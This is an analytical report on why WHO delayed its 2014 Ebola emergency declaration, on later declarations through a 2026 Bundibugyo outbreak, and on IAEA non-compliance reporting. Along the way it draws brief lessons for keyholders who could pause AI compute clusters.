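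The recorded figures appeared to support them. Guinea never counted more than 50 new cases in a week during May, and Liberia reported none between 9 April and the end of May. Armand Sprecher, an MSF doctor, later explained what the figures did not show. Clinics in southern Guinea were admitting only a few patients, but most were close to death because their families had hidden them until they were too ill to hide. At the end of a normal outbreak, he said, many people come for testing and few have the disease. By the last week of July, the three countries were recording more than 250 cases a week.

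The Regulations' weaker notification rule for Ebola cannot have caused the delay in 2014, because Guinea had reported the outbreak in March. States must always notify WHO of smallpox, SARS, wild polio and new types of human influenza, but for Ebola they must first assess how serious and unusual the event is.

Misplaced confidence explains the delay in April and May well. If Chan had convened a committee then, its members might have shared Heymann's and Rollin's view and advised her to wait. Misplaced confidence explains the delay in June and July less well, because by then the outbreak had broken all records and WHO's own staff in Africa wanted a declaration. If WHO officials had simply thought that the epidemic would burn out, they would not have needed to warn Chan in the June memo that a meeting might offend anybody.

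### Too few people, and warnings that went nowhere

WHO had about 7,000 employees and monitored some 800 outbreaks a year. Its outbreak department shrank by about 20% in 2013, and the panel found that the Africa office's core team for outbreaks and emergencies had fewer than ten people for the whole region. In 2014 WHO was also dealing with polio and Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS). At a meeting in Geneva on 2 June, WHO scientist Stephane Hugonnet said the organisation was "overwhelmed with outbreaks".

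The staff shortage probably made the response worse. Marc Poncin, who led MSF's work in Guinea, said that many of the managers WHO sent to Conakry had no idea how to handle an Ebola epidemic. The panel found that nobody compiled and shared the data in time, which left Geneva with a poor picture of the outbreak. But the shortage is a weaker explanation for the late declaration, because a ten-hour teleconference needs few people and WHO convened experts on polio that spring.

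Critics also blamed the Africa office for deferring to governments. Oyewale Tomori, a former WHO official who later sat on the Ebola committee, said WHO tended to reward staff who deferred to them. But the proposal to declare an emergency came from senior staff in Africa, and the recorded objections came from headquarters in Geneva.

The panel thought that early warnings had either not reached WHO's leaders or not impressed them. Some did reach Chan, at least in June. The memo of 10 June was addressed to her. That same month Bruce Aylward, who normally ran WHO's polio work, alerted her to serious concerns about WHO's leadership, according to Canadian Underwriter's *UN document admits WHO badly fumbled response to Ebola* (2014). In its first report, in May 2015, the panel still could not explain why warnings from May to July 2014 had not led to an adequate response (Medical Xpress' *Experts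 denounce WHO's slow Ebola response* (2015)).

Misleading figures, a shortage of staff and confidence in old methods most likely kept WHO from considering a declaration before June. Fear of offending governments is the best documented reason for the wait after that. It is less clear why WHO waited between 20 July and 6 August, since the documents Cheng and Satter describe contain little about those weeks.

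### What the delay cost

By 13 March 2016, Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone had recorded 28,603 confirmed, probable or suspected Ebola cases and 11,301 deaths. These figures are from WHO's *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2016), the report of a committee that reviewed the Regulations after the epidemic. The report also cites an estimate that more than 10,000 other people died of malaria, HIV/AIDS and tuberculosis because they could not get their usual health care. More than nine-tenths of the recorded Ebola deaths came after WHO declared an emergency in August 2014, but it is much harder to say how many of them an earlier declaration would have prevented.

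An earlier response would certainly have faced a smaller epidemic. In early June the number of infections had only just passed the previous record of 425, set in Uganda in 2000. By 8 August nearly 1,000 people had died, and Siedner and colleagues count about 3,000 deaths six weeks later. Deaths therefore doubled about every 27 days, and at that rate a 63-day delay would multiply the total by about five. This is only a rough estimate, because the rate probably varied and many cases went unrecorded.

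Models of treatment better indicate the harm caused by late help, though they do not estimate the effect of an earlier declaration. *Effectiveness of Ebola Treatment Units and Community Care Centers* (CDC) simulated the epidemic in Liberia up to 31 October 2014, then removed different kinds of care from 23 September onwards. With care in place, the model produced 6,218 cases, close to the 6,525 that Liberia reported.

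| Care removed from 23 September | Estimated additional cases by 31 October |
|---|---|
| Ebola treatment units | 2,244 |
| Community care centres and similar settings | 4,487 |
| Both | 9,097 |

With neither kind of care, Liberia would have had about two and a half times as many cases after less than six weeks. Removing both did more harm than the sum of removing each one alone, because each additional patient would have infected others who also went without care. The result depends on the modellers' assumption about how much isolation reduces infection. It also covers a period when the epidemic was already large. Opening the same beds in June would have prevented fewer infections in the first few weeks, but each infection prevented then would have prevented a longer chain of later ones.

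*Harnessing Case Isolation and Ring Vaccination to Control Ebola* estimates that control efforts expanded on 5 September in Liberia and on 8 October in Sierra Leone, 33 days later. Its model predicted 3,899 confirmed cases in Liberia and 10,425 in Sierra Leone. The later start may explain part of this gap, but the two countries also differed in other ways, so the comparison can't show how much the delay contributed.

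Researchers also disagree about how much the additional beds achieved. The United Nations set a target of two treatment beds for every suspected or confirmed case and met it in January 2015, when cases were already falling in most areas, according to *The Ebola outbreak, 2013–2016*. Some researchers still regard the beds as the most important measure, while others think they came too late. *Temporal Changes in Ebola Transmission in Sierra Leone* notes that the new treatment centres there opened while health workers were also making funerals safer and working more closely with communities. This overlap makes it difficult to credit any one measure.

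### Why a declaration is not a response

WHO told the Associated Press that people confuse a PHEIC with WHO's operational response, which it said had been strong from the start. By mid-April it was coordinating about 65 foreign experts in Guinea. WHO also grades emergencies on a separate internal scale, which determines how many staff and how much money it commits. The outbreak was at grade 2 by 17 April, and WHO raised it to grade 3, the highest, on 24 July, two weeks before the declaration. So in principle WHO could have sent more help without declaring a PHEIC.

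The panel found that WHO activated many of its procedures late because of its judgement about whether to declare an emergency. Briand told the Associated Press that WHO's role was to give countries technical assistance and that it was "not made for operations". If so, most of the doctors, beds and money had to come from governments, and a declaration was WHO's main formal means of alerting them.

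After the declaration, the United States ordered up to 3,000 troops to West Africa, Cuba sent more than 400 health workers, and Britain and France promised clinics. But the main American commitment came about six weeks after the declaration, and the UN took 42 days to establish its emergency mission, on 19 September. Control efforts expanded 28 days after the declaration in Liberia and 61 days after in Sierra Leone, according to dates estimated in *Harnessing Case Isolation and Ring Vaccination to Control Ebola*.

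Other events in those weeks also pushed governments to act. Two American missionaries fell ill in Liberia and flew home for treatment in early August, and newspapers printed pictures of patients lying in the streets of Monrovia. Kevin De Cock, who led the CDC's team in Liberia, believed that the missionaries' evacuation and a later case in Texas did most to persuade the rest of the world that Ebola was its problem too.

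Aylward, who later led WHO's Ebola work, doubted that an earlier declaration would have helped. He had expected governments to send people and money, but many restricted travel instead, and he thought the overall response slowed after the declaration. Matthieu Kamwa, a former WHO representative in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, answered that people had died because nobody acted. Aylward is right that a declaration can set off harmful restrictions, but governments imposed some of them before August, and the large deployments came only after the declaration. An earlier declaration would probably have brought forward both the restrictions and the help. The main American commitment might still have taken six weeks after a declaration in June, but the epidemic would have been much smaller when help arrived.

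### Who may call a meeting

Under the Regulations, the Director-General convenes the Emergency Committee. WHO staff in Africa could propose a declaration, and Joanne Liu, MSF's international president, could tell Director-General Margaret Chan in person that she had the authority to make one, but neither the staff nor Liu could put the question to the committee's experts.

The panel partly blamed the lack of any step between an ordinary outbreak and a PHEIC. It recommended an intermediate alert, deadlines for decisions and a list of experts cleared in advance. Fidler (2015), in *Ebola Report Misses Mark on International Health Regulations*, replied that Chan already had an intermediate step, because she could convene the committee without declaring a PHEIC. She had done so nine times for MERS, and he thought those meetings had kept attention on the disease and produced useful guidance. He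 criticized the panel for not asking why she did not do the same for Ebola.

The June memo explains at least part of the delay. Chan's advisers feared that a meeting would alert other countries, which is why Fidler values one. If calling a meeting raises the alarm, a government has as much reason to oppose the meeting as the declaration. An intermediate alert that named Guinea would have had the same problem.

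To get round this, the committee that reviewed the Regulations recommended in 2016 that a standing advisory committee regularly review WHO's risk assessments. It also recommended a new intermediate alert. The standing committee would meet on fixed dates and consider every country with a serious outbreak. Holding a meeting would therefore not accuse any one country, and no government would have a meeting about its own outbreak to prevent.

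If such a committee had met once a month in 2014 and had to discuss every outbreak at grade 2 or above, Ebola would have been on its agenda from April, and the committee would have met about four times before 6 August. The April and May meetings might well have advised waiting, given what experts then believed. But the staff in Africa would have waited no more than a month after 4 June to put their case, so the experts would have heard it by about 4 July, 33 days earlier than they did.

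If the committee met routinely, a meeting would no longer raise an alarm, which is what Fidler valued about meetings, so the committee's published advice would have to raise it instead. A committee that looked at all 800 outbreaks a year would have little time for any of them. If it looked only at those above a certain grade, governments would lobby the officials who assign the grades. WHO could limit this by letting several people add an outbreak to the agenda, such as the head of a regional office, the committee's chair or any three of its members. They should not all depend on the same superior, because in June 2014 the staff who wanted a declaration had to ask officials in Geneva who opposed it.

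The keyholders for AI compute would face the same problem if they met only when somebody suspected a particular country or company. Asking for a special meeting about one government's data centre would amount to accusing that government of planning to seize power, and its allies among the keyholders would resist. Regular calls that covered every licensed cluster would avoid this. One call a day would be too few to stop chips within 12 hours of a warning, because a warning that arrived just after a call would wait almost 24 hours for the next one. Calls every six hours would leave the keyholders at least six hours to decide. Any keyholder should also be able to call a meeting sooner, without giving a reason in advance.

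## Letting one official decide, in WHO emergencies from 2003 to 2026

The International Health Regulations allow WHO's Director-General alone to declare an emergency, so Margaret Chan could have declared one over Ebola months earlier than she did in 2014. Chan held this power from 2007, when the present Regulations took effect, until 2017, and Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus has held it since. Tedros has made both the slowest declaration and the fastest. In 2019 he declared an emergency 350 days after the Democratic Republic of the Congo announced an Ebola outbreak, and in 2026 he declared one 12 days after WHO received an alert about another. He could have acted quickly both times, so something other than who decides must explain the difference in speed.

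### The procedure in Article 12

Article 12 of the Regulations sets out the steps, and the European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024) reproduces its current wording. The Director-General first judges whether an event is an emergency, meaning that it is extraordinary, endangers other states through the international spread of disease, and may require a coordinated international response. If the event seems to qualify, the Director-General must consult the government of the country where it is happening.

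If the government agrees, the Director-General can declare the emergency straight away, and then needs the Emergency Committee's advice only on what temporary recommendations to make to states. If they don't agree within 48 hours, the Director-General must ask the committee whether there is an emergency, and the government may put its case to the experts. After hearing the committee's view, the Director-General decides, and can overrule the government, the committee or both. An unwilling government can therefore delay a declaration by 48 hours plus the time the committee takes to meet, but cannot veto it.

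Governments amended the Regulations in June 2024, and the changes took effect on 19 September 2025. The amendments kept the 48-hour period and the Director-General's final say. They added a status above the PHEIC, the "pandemic emergency", for a communicable disease that spreads widely within many states, exceeds what their health systems can handle, and causes substantial social or economic disruption. Each of these must be happening or be at high risk of happening, and the disease must also require rapid and fair international action that involves whole governments. After finding that a PHEIC exists, the Director-General decides separately whether it is also a pandemic emergency. The amendments did not create the intermediate alert below a PHEIC that reviewers had recommended after the West African epidemic.

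Another amendment concerns states that refuse WHO's help in assessing an outbreak. The rules used to say that WHO "may" tell other governments what it knew, and now say that it "should" if the risk is large enough. Otherwise, WHO generally must not share a state's reports with other governments until certain conditions are met, such as the declaration of a PHEIC. An early declaration can therefore allow WHO to share information as well as raise an alarm.

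The temporary recommendations expire after three months unless the Director-General extends them. The declaration itself lasts until the Director-General ends it after consulting the affected states and the committee.

### Nine declarations

WHO has convened 12 Emergency Committees under the present Regulations and declared nine emergencies, according to Tribune Online's *Ebola* (2026). The other three committees dealt with MERS, yellow fever and a small Ebola outbreak in western Congo in 2018.

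| Emergency | First notice | Declaration | Days between | Committee meetings before the declaration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1N1 influenza | 12 April 2009, Mexico reports an outbreak of respiratory illness | 25 April 2009 | 13 | 1 |
| Polio | No single notice | 5 May 2014 | Not applicable | 1 |
| Ebola in West Africa | 23 March 2014, WHO announces the outbreak | 8 August 2014 | 138 | 1 |
| Birth defects linked to Zika | 30 October 2015, Brazil reports a rise in microcephaly | 1 February 2016 | 94 | 1 |
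| Ebola in eastern Congo | 1 August 2018, Congo announces the outbreak | 17 July 2019 | 350 | 4 |
| COVID-19 | 31 December 2019, WHO learns of pneumonia cases in Wuhan | 30 January 2020 | 30 | 2 |
| Mpox | 7 May 2022, the United Kingdom reports a case | 23 July 2022 | 77 | 2 |
| Mpox, mainly a new strain | 23 November 2023, WHO publishes a notice on mpox in Congo | 14 August 2024 | 265 | 1 |
| Ebola (Bundibugyo) in Congo and Uganda | 5 May 2026, WHO receives an alert about an unknown illness | 17 May 2026 | 12 | 0 |

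These intervals are only roughly comparable, because the starting points differ. Polio had circulated for decades when Chan declared an emergency over its renewed spread between countries. The count for Zika would be about 270 days instead of 94 if it began with WHO's first alert about the virus in May 2015. But the emergency concerned a rise in babies born with unusually small heads, which Brazil did not report until October. The 265 days for mpox in 2024 overstate the delay, because scientists identified the new strain several months after the notice.

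### SARS: warnings without clear authority

The power to declare an emergency grew out of steps that WHO improvised in 2003. That February, China told WHO about an outbreak of severe pneumonia in Guangdong province that had begun the previous November. The Regulations then in force, from 1969, covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever, and had no provision for warning travellers away from a country. Gro Harlem Brundtland, then the Director-General, still issued a global alert on 12 March. On 2 April WHO advised people to postpone non-essential travel to Hong Kong and Guangdong, and on 23 April it added Beijing, Shanxi province and Toronto.

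Canadian officials protested that Toronto had its outbreak under control, and WHO withdrew the advice about the city within a week. The worldwide outbreak was over by July, after about 8,100 cases and 774 deaths. Its end can't be credited to the travel warnings alone, because SARS patients were most infectious when they were already seriously ill, which made it easier for hospitals to find and isolate them in time.

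Brundtland had no expert committee to wait for and no formal duty to seek a government's agreement. In May 2003 the World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of WHO's member states, endorsed the use of unofficial reports and gave WHO a mandate to issue alerts. The revised Regulations of 2005 formalized what Brundtland had done by giving the Director-General a clear legal power to declare an emergency, but slowed it down by requiring consultation with the government concerned and an expert committee.

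### Influenza in 2009: fast, then accused of overreacting

On 23 April 2009 laboratory tests showed that severe cases of influenza in Mexico came from the same new virus as milder ones in California. The first Emergency Committee under the new Regulations met two days later, and Chan declared a PHEIC the same day. On 11 June she announced a pandemic, a separate step under WHO's influenza plan.

Most patients had only mild illness. Several governments had contracts that obliged them to buy vaccine once WHO announced a pandemic, and they ended up with millions of unused doses. In 2010 the *BMJ* reported that experts who had helped write WHO's pandemic guidance had received money from drug companies. To protect the committee's members from lobbying, WHO kept their names secret until the emergency ended that August, which made the suspicion worse.

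A review committee under Harvey Fineberg, president of the US Institute of Medicine, found no evidence of malfeasance in its 2011 report, but it criticised WHO for keeping the emergency committee's membership secret and for lacking a consistent measure of pandemic severity. WHO now publishes the members' names. The charge of overreaction has since weakened. Researchers led by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention later estimated that the virus killed about 150,000 to 575,000 people in its first year, many times the roughly 18,500 laboratory-confirmed deaths.

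The vaccine contracts depended on the announcement in June. The PHEIC declaration in April committed nobody to spending anything and drew much less criticism. An official can decide early with less risk when a mistaken decision has no automatic consequences.

### Waiting for the experts over Congo and COVID-19

Tedros convened a committee on the Ebola outbreak in eastern Congo on 17 October 2018, 77 days after it became public. The committee advised against a declaration then, again in April 2019, and again on 14 June, days after the virus had crossed into Uganda. Its acting chair argued in June that a declaration would do little good and might do harm. Members feared that neighbouring countries would close their borders and cut off trade and the response. The committee recommended a declaration on 17 July, three days after a case appeared in Goma, a city of more than a million people on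 the Rwandan border. By then there had been about 2,500 cases and nearly 1,700 deaths.

The committee's reluctance accounts for 273 of the 350 days, and Tedros accepted its advice every time. The delay probably did less harm than the one in 2014, because WHO had given the outbreak its highest internal grade in August 2018 and sent hundreds of staff. But the cases in Uganda in June 2019 were strong evidence of international spread.

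In January 2020 the committee on the new coronavirus met on the 22nd and 23rd and split roughly in half over whether the outbreak was a PHEIC. Tedros could have decided himself, but he waited and called the members back on 30 January, when they agreed that it was and he declared one. Confirmed cases had risen from fewer than 600 to more than 7,800 in that week. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which reviewed the global response to COVID-19, concluded in 2021 that the outbreak had probably met the criteria by 22 January. The panel also found that many governments did little throughout February, even after the declaration, so it is unclear what an extra week's warning would have changed.

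### Overruling the experts on mpox

Mpox spread through dozens of countries in May and June 2022, mainly among men who have sex with men. At its first meeting on 23 June, most of the committee advised against a declaration. When the members met again on 21 July, nine were against and six in favour. Two days later Tedros declared a PHEIC, the first time a Director-General had done so without the committee's agreement. There were then more than 16,000 cases in 75 countries and territories.

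Some members had worried that a declaration would stigmatise gay men, and others that mpox killed too few people to count as an emergency. Neither concern is among the three criteria. By overruling the committee, Tedros avoided waiting for it to change its mind. But he did so 30 days after its first meeting, when he had deferred to it, so he had already lost most of the time he could have saved.

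Researchers had already found fault with the committees' public reasoning. Mullen, Potter and colleagues (2020), in *An analysis of International Health Regulations Emergency Committees and Public Health Emergency of International Concern Designations*, read 66 committee statements about nine outbreaks and noted which of the three criteria each one relied on. They found that committees often failed to explain which criteria an event had met, and interpreted the criteria vaguely and inconsistently. These statements are public summaries, so the members may have reasoned more carefully in private. But the statements give little help to an official who wants to depart from the advice, or to a government that wants to check whether the official was right.

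### 17 May 2026: declaring first and asking afterwards

In May 2026 Tedros became the first Director-General to declare a PHEIC before convening a committee, which Article 12 had always allowed. The Congolese and Ugandan health ministries confirmed the Bundibugyo virus on Friday 15 May, and he declared the PHEIC early on Sunday after consulting both ministers. "I did not do this lightly", he told the World Health Assembly on 19 May, citing the scale and speed of the epidemic, according to UNOG Newsroom's *WHO Director General update on Ebola in DRC and Uganda* (2026).

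Tedros's statement took the criteria one at a time, as Mullen and colleagues had wanted the committees to do. To show that the event was extraordinary, WHO pointed out that eight of the first 13 samples analysed in Kinshasa were positive. With eight confirmed and 246 suspected cases, such a high share suggested that most of the outbreak was still undetected. Two travellers from Congo with no apparent link to each other had also fallen ill in Kampala, the Ugandan capital, and tested positive within 24 hours of each other, so Tedros did not have to predict international spread. Health workers had died, fighting made parts of the province hard to reach, and no vaccine or treatment was approved for this species.

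The speed led to a small error. The first version of the statement included a confirmed case in Kinshasa, but a second test found that the patient did not have the virus. WHO corrected the text the same day. The two cases in Kampala were still enough to show international spread.

The committee met on 19 May and agreed that the event was a PHEIC but not a pandemic emergency. Waiting for it would have delayed Tedros's declaration by two days. It would also have delayed practical advice, because the declaration included WHO's own list of measures for affected countries, their neighbours and everyone else.

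Both governments' agreement mattered as much as Tedros's willingness. If Congo had objected on 15 May, Tedros would have had to wait 48 hours, until 17 May, before convening the experts. The experts in fact took two days, so at the same pace he could have made a declaration on about 19 May. A determined objection would have delayed the declaration by around two days, which is a small delay in an epidemic. For a keyholder with 12 hours to stop a cluster of AI chips, the 48-hour wait alone would be too long.

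*What leads to a Public Health Emergency of International Concern?* (Craig, Sheel and colleagues, 2026) compares the Ebola declaration with Tedros's decision not to declare an emergency over hantavirus. In the same weeks, a strain of hantavirus that can pass between people infected 11 passengers and crew on a cruise ship, the *MV Hondius*, and killed three of them. That death rate of 27% was close to the 33% among suspected Ebola patients by mid-May. But hantavirus rarely spreads from person to person, and the ship's outbreak hardly grew after WHO learned of it. Craig and colleagues think politics also mattered, because the memory of the West African epidemic gave WHO a strong reason to act early on any Ebola outbreak. Even so, the contrast suggests that one official can act fast without declaring every frightening outbreak an emergency.

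### Where the days went

Tedros needed two days after confirmation. Most of the delay had come earlier.

| Interval in 2026 | Days | Who could have shortened it |
|---|---|---|
| First known symptoms (24 April) to the alert (5 May) | 11 | Local clinics and health authorities |
| Alert to confirmation of the virus (15 May) | 10 | Investigators and laboratories |
| Confirmation to declaration (17 May) | 2 | The Director-General and the two governments |

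For the first 21 of these 23 days, there was no confirmed disease to declare an emergency about. The true interval was longer, because the first known patient was a health worker who had probably caught the virus from someone else. Think Global Health mentions unexplained reports of an illness like Ebola in March, and the Red Cross believed that three of its workers who later died had been exposed late that month. *Operational epidemiology of the early phase of the 2026 Bundibugyo virus disease* (Akem and Oben, 2026) cites modelling by Imperial College London that estimated 400 to 800 cases in Congo by 17 May and did not rule out more than 1,000.

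The GeneXpert Ebola cartridge, which gives a result near the patient without a full laboratory, missed the virus because it was designed to detect the Zaire species, the cause of most earlier outbreaks. Akande, Bright and colleagues (2026) write in *Known pathogen, unprepared system* that the negative results may have persuaded clinicians that they were dealing with malaria or another illness with similar early symptoms. Tedros said health workers in eastern Congo would naturally take the symptoms themselves for malaria or typhoid, according to Health Policy Watch's *Ebola outbreak is a deadly regional threat*. The samples travelled about 3,000 kilometres to Kinshasa, according to Akande and colleagues. Sequencing there identified the species within 16 hours.

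Kinshasa already had two commercial kits that could detect the virus, but no way to use them near the patients. Developing one promised little profit. Researchers had known the Bundibugyo species since 2007, but its two earlier outbreaks were small, and none of 94 products in development against this family of viruses targeted it specifically. After the declaration, Congo went from one laboratory that could detect the virus to 19, which together processed more than 3,000 tests a day. A declaration can help speed up such an expansion, but its size also shows how much capacity was missing in April.

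*Closing Critical Gaps in the 2026 Bundibugyo Ebola Response*, an editorial, says the test delayed detection by weeks. Akande and colleagues are more cautious, and the dates support their caution, at least for the period after the alert. Akem and Oben count nine days from the first signal on 5 May to the first positive result on 14 May, so the negative tests can have delayed detection by at most nine days after WHO knew of the illness. They may have caused a longer delay before the alert if earlier clusters also tested negative, as regional reports suggest.

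American cuts are another possible cause. *The cost of blind spots* argues that the closure of the US Agency for International Development (USAID) in 2025 weakened outbreak detection worldwide. In 2023 American agencies had provided all of the $8.3 million in publicly recorded funding for research on Ebola tests. The cuts may well have reduced the number of trained people looking for unusual deaths in Ituri, but they cannot explain why the test cartridge missed the Bundibugyo species, which it had never tested for.

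WHO's handling of the alert is also open to criticism, because it knew of a suspected outbreak on 5 May and made no public announcement until the test results came back ten days later. Think Global Health reported that some critics thought WHO was too slow to share the notification. A warning saying only that health workers were dying of an unknown illness might have alerted hospitals across the border sooner, but it could also have frightened people about what might have been malaria. Tedros could have given such a warning without a declaration, but he would have had to follow the rules on confidentiality.

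*Delays in Global Disease Outbreak Responses* (Hoffman and Silverberg, 2018) compares H1N1 influenza, the West African Ebola epidemic and Zika, and separates the time lost to weak surveillance from the time lost in mobilising governments once somebody had raised the alarm. It offers seven hypotheses about what makes delays longer or shorter. Three outbreaks are too few to test them, and the paper presents them only as a starting point for research. The delays before WHO's emergency declarations fit its distinction. In 2014 WHO had the information and hesitated for months, whereas in 2026 the information came late and the decision followed almost at once. Giving one official the power to decide can shorten only the delay after the alarm is raised.

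### Why Uganda did better

Uganda faced the same virus in the same month. In *Early Action Review of Detection, Notification, and Response Timeliness*, Kayiwa, Bbuye and colleagues (2026) measured its response against the 7-1-7 target, which allows seven days to detect an outbreak, one day to notify the authorities, and seven days to complete the first seven response actions, such as laboratory confirmation and infection control. Uganda detected the outbreak six days after the first infected traveller crossed the border, notified the authorities the same day, and completed the early response actions two days later, on 16 May. In an earlier assessment of 41 events in five countries, 54% met the detection target and 49% met the response target.

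Uganda had therefore completed its first response the day before Tedros declared the emergency. It appointed an incident commander within three hours of confirming the first case. It already had mobile laboratories, stockpiles and trained teams from nearly 20 years of similar outbreaks, and its officials had heard informally of suspected cases in Ituri beforehand. By 8 July Uganda had 20 confirmed cases, only five of which were transmitted inside the country.

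The contrast with Congo is less stark for two reasons. Uganda's response was timed from the arrival of an infected person, whereas Congo had to notice a disease emerging in a mining area amid fighting. Uganda's health ministry and its partners also produced the review themselves, and they acknowledge that participants may have wanted to look good. But the order of events is not in doubt, and even a much earlier international decision could have brought the Ugandan response forward by a few hours at most.

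### Six months after the declaration

The declaration quickly attracted money, though some of the pledges may not have lasted. Tedros approved another $3.4 million from WHO's emergency fund, and the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and the Gates Foundation promised support. Think Global Health reports that on 28 May the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention claimed pledges had shrunk from $500 million to $290 million within a week. The epidemic in Congo grew as follows.

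| Date in 2026 | Confirmed cases in Congo | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 16 May | 8 | 4 |
| 27 May | 125 | 17 |
| 9 August | 4,381 | 2,011 |
| 5 October | 8,665 | 4,178 |
| 24 November | More than 12,000 | More than 5,900 |

The August figures come from *Ebola Virus Disease in the Era of One Health and Global Preparedness*, the October figures from Akande and colleagues, and the latest from Xinhua's *WHO updates Ebola response recommendations, urging better security and faster research* (2026). The Xinhua article uses only the word "cases" and may include some that no laboratory had confirmed. Part of the early rise reflects better testing. From August to late November, Congo averaged about 70 new reported cases a day, so the epidemic had stopped accelerating but was far from under control.

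The committee advised Tedros to keep the emergency in place at its second meeting, on 18 August, and its third, on 17 November, and he did so both times. At the third meeting, it called for faster trials of vaccines and treatments, safer injections in clinics, and shorter gaps between first symptoms and diagnosis. By then WHO had verified at least 94 attacks on health care in Congo since May. Violence on that scale keeps contact tracers away from patients, and an emergency declaration does little to stop it.

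The committee's advice took longer to reach governments each time. Tedros issued recommendations three days after the first meeting, six days after the second and eight days after the third. Recommendations expire after three months, which should have set a deadline for replacing them. Unless WHO extended them separately, the 22 May recommendations would have expired on 22 August, two days before their replacements, and the 24 August recommendations on 24 November, one day before the next set. A gap of a day or two does little harm when the recommendations are only advice.

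### The case against one official

One person is easier to pressure than 35 governments. The Director-General needs member states' votes to win a second term and their voluntary contributions to pay for most of WHO's work. Critics, chiefly the American government, accused Tedros of deferring to China in January 2020. He met President Xi Jinping in Beijing on 28 January and praised China's response when he declared the emergency two days later. The evidence that deference to China delayed the declaration is thin, however, because half of the committee had advised waiting, and that alone could explain the delay. The 2014 epidemic is a better-documented example, because Chan's senior staff told her that a meeting might offend the governments concerned.

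A failure to act is also harder to challenge than a bad decision. When Tedros overruled the committee on mpox, he had to give reasons, and anyone could compare them with the criteria. No rule requires a Director-General to explain why an outbreak never reached a committee. That is another reason to let several people put an outbreak on the agenda.

The record gives less support to the worry about false alarms. Two Directors-General have made nine declarations in 19 years, and only the one in 2009 drew widespread accusations of overreaction. Critics have more often complained that declarations came too late. This record may partly reflect how little a declaration compels anyone to do. If it automatically closed borders or cancelled contracts, Directors-General would face far stronger lobbying, and each mistake would do more harm.

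The political scientist Christian Kreuder-Sonnen argues in *Emergency Powers of International Organizations* (2019) that organisations often claim exceptional authority in an emergency, and that this authority afterwards either becomes part of the normal rules, a "ratchet", or provokes a backlash that rolls it back. In his view, the outcome depends on who makes the more convincing case about whether the measures were proportionate. SARS is one of his examples of a ratchet, since Brundtland's improvised practice of issuing warnings became law two years later. After the 2009 influenza pandemic, WHO's critics made the more convincing case, and WHO had to accept more scrutiny.

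His theory helps to explain how the Director-General obtained the power, but a ratchet is not necessarily an abuse. Governments debated the 2005 Regulations for two years and added safeguards that Brundtland had not had to observe. The way emergencies end is more troubling. The COVID-19 emergency lasted more than three years. The polio emergency, which Chan declared in May 2014, was still in force in 2025, and WHO kept renewing its recommendations. Under the Regulations, temporary recommendations may not continue beyond the second World Health Assembly after the declaration, which for polio was in May 2015. Polio remains dangerous, and a renewal every three months at least makes the committee review the evidence. But WHO has exceeded the limit by about ten years, so the limit gives little protection against a more harmful use of emergency power.

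Delegation helps most in the first days, when speed matters most and one official can act on incomplete evidence. The dangers of capture and permanence grow later, when other people have time to examine the decision. The order of events in May 2026 allows for both speed and review. One person made the declaration, the reasons were published, and a panel of outside experts met two days later.

The declaration did not need the experts' confirmation, however, and their disagreement would not have automatically changed anything. That is tolerable because the declaration binds nobody. But if one official could place a temporary hold on a cluster of AI chips, the operator would lose the use of them at once, and a review whose result the official could ignore would be a much weaker safeguard.

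## Leaving the decision to a board of states, as the IAEA does

The IAEA's Director-General can warn about a state, but only the Board of Governors can find it in non-compliance or report it to the UN Security Council, and the Board's members are states with their own alliances and disputes. Since 1991 the Board has found six states in non-compliance, including Iran twice. The time from the first warning to the report has ranged from seven weeks to about eight years.

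Diplomats and journalists call this report a referral. The IAEA's lawyers dislike the word because it suggests that the Board hands the case over, when the Board continues to deal with it.

### From an inspector's doubt to the Security Council

Inspectors compare the nuclear material they find at a site with the amount the state has declared. They first try to resolve any gap with the people who run the site. If that fails, they report it to their section head in Vienna, and it goes to a division director and then to the Deputy Director-General for Safeguards. Every month, the deputy signs a list of such problems and gives it to the Director-General (Findlay 2015, *Proliferation Alert! The IAEA and Non-Compliance Reporting*). Most of the problems have ordinary causes, such as broken equipment.

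Some serious cases start below the threshold for concern. The first gap inspectors found in North Korea was 60 grams, but the IAEA counts a gap as a discrepancy only above 100 grams. Olli Heinonen, an inspector who later ran the safeguards department, thought it should be reported anyway because the North Koreans had been evasive. After considerable debate, the staff told the Director-General.

The Director-General then chooses between dealing with the government himself and going to the Board. He can summon the ambassador, write to a minister or visit the capital, and the threat of a report to the Board is sometimes enough. Inspectors found particles of highly enriched uranium in Egypt in 2007 and 2008, and when an IAEA official mentioned this in a speech, the Egyptian government sent a letter accusing the Agency of incompetence or ill intention. Mohamed ElBaradei, then Director-General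 and himself an Egyptian, told the ambassador to withdraw the letter or he would give the Board a detailed account of Egypt's own incompetence, and a conciliatory letter arrived within days.

If the Director-General goes to the Board, his experts brief the members and the accused state can reply. The Board usually meets in March, June, September and late in the year, but it can call a special session. It can ask for more reports, demand cooperation, make a finding, report the state to the Council or cut off the IAEA's technical assistance. Only the Council can impose binding sanctions or authorise force. That takes nine of its 15 votes, and any of its five permanent members can veto the decision.

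### Automatic on paper, discretionary in practice

The IAEA's founders seem to have wanted a reporting process that nobody could stop once an inspector had found a violation. Under Article XII.C of the 1957 Statute, inspectors "shall" report any non-compliance to the Director-General, who "shall thereupon" send the report to the Board, and the Board "shall" report it to the Security Council, the General Assembly and all member states. The article has no exception for small breaches and does not allow the Board to wait. But its drafters were thinking of the IAEA's own projects with member states, which they expected to be the agency's main work.

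The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 required states without nuclear weapons to put all their nuclear material under safeguards. The IAEA's agreements with these states are looser than the Statute, and practice has become looser still.

| Step | Statute | Safeguards agreements under the NPT | Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director-General to Board | Must pass on any non-compliance | Reports "relevant information" | Tries to settle the matter with the state first |
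| Board's finding | No allowance for delay | Must give the state "every reasonable opportunity" to reassure the Board | Seeks consensus and asks for more reports |
| Board to Council | "Shall" report | "May" report | Reports at once, reports months later, or reports for information only |

The agreements also lower the standard of proof. Under Article 19, the Board can act if the IAEA is unable to verify that a state has not diverted material to weapons, even without finding that it has. A state's refusal to cooperate could therefore be grounds for a report.

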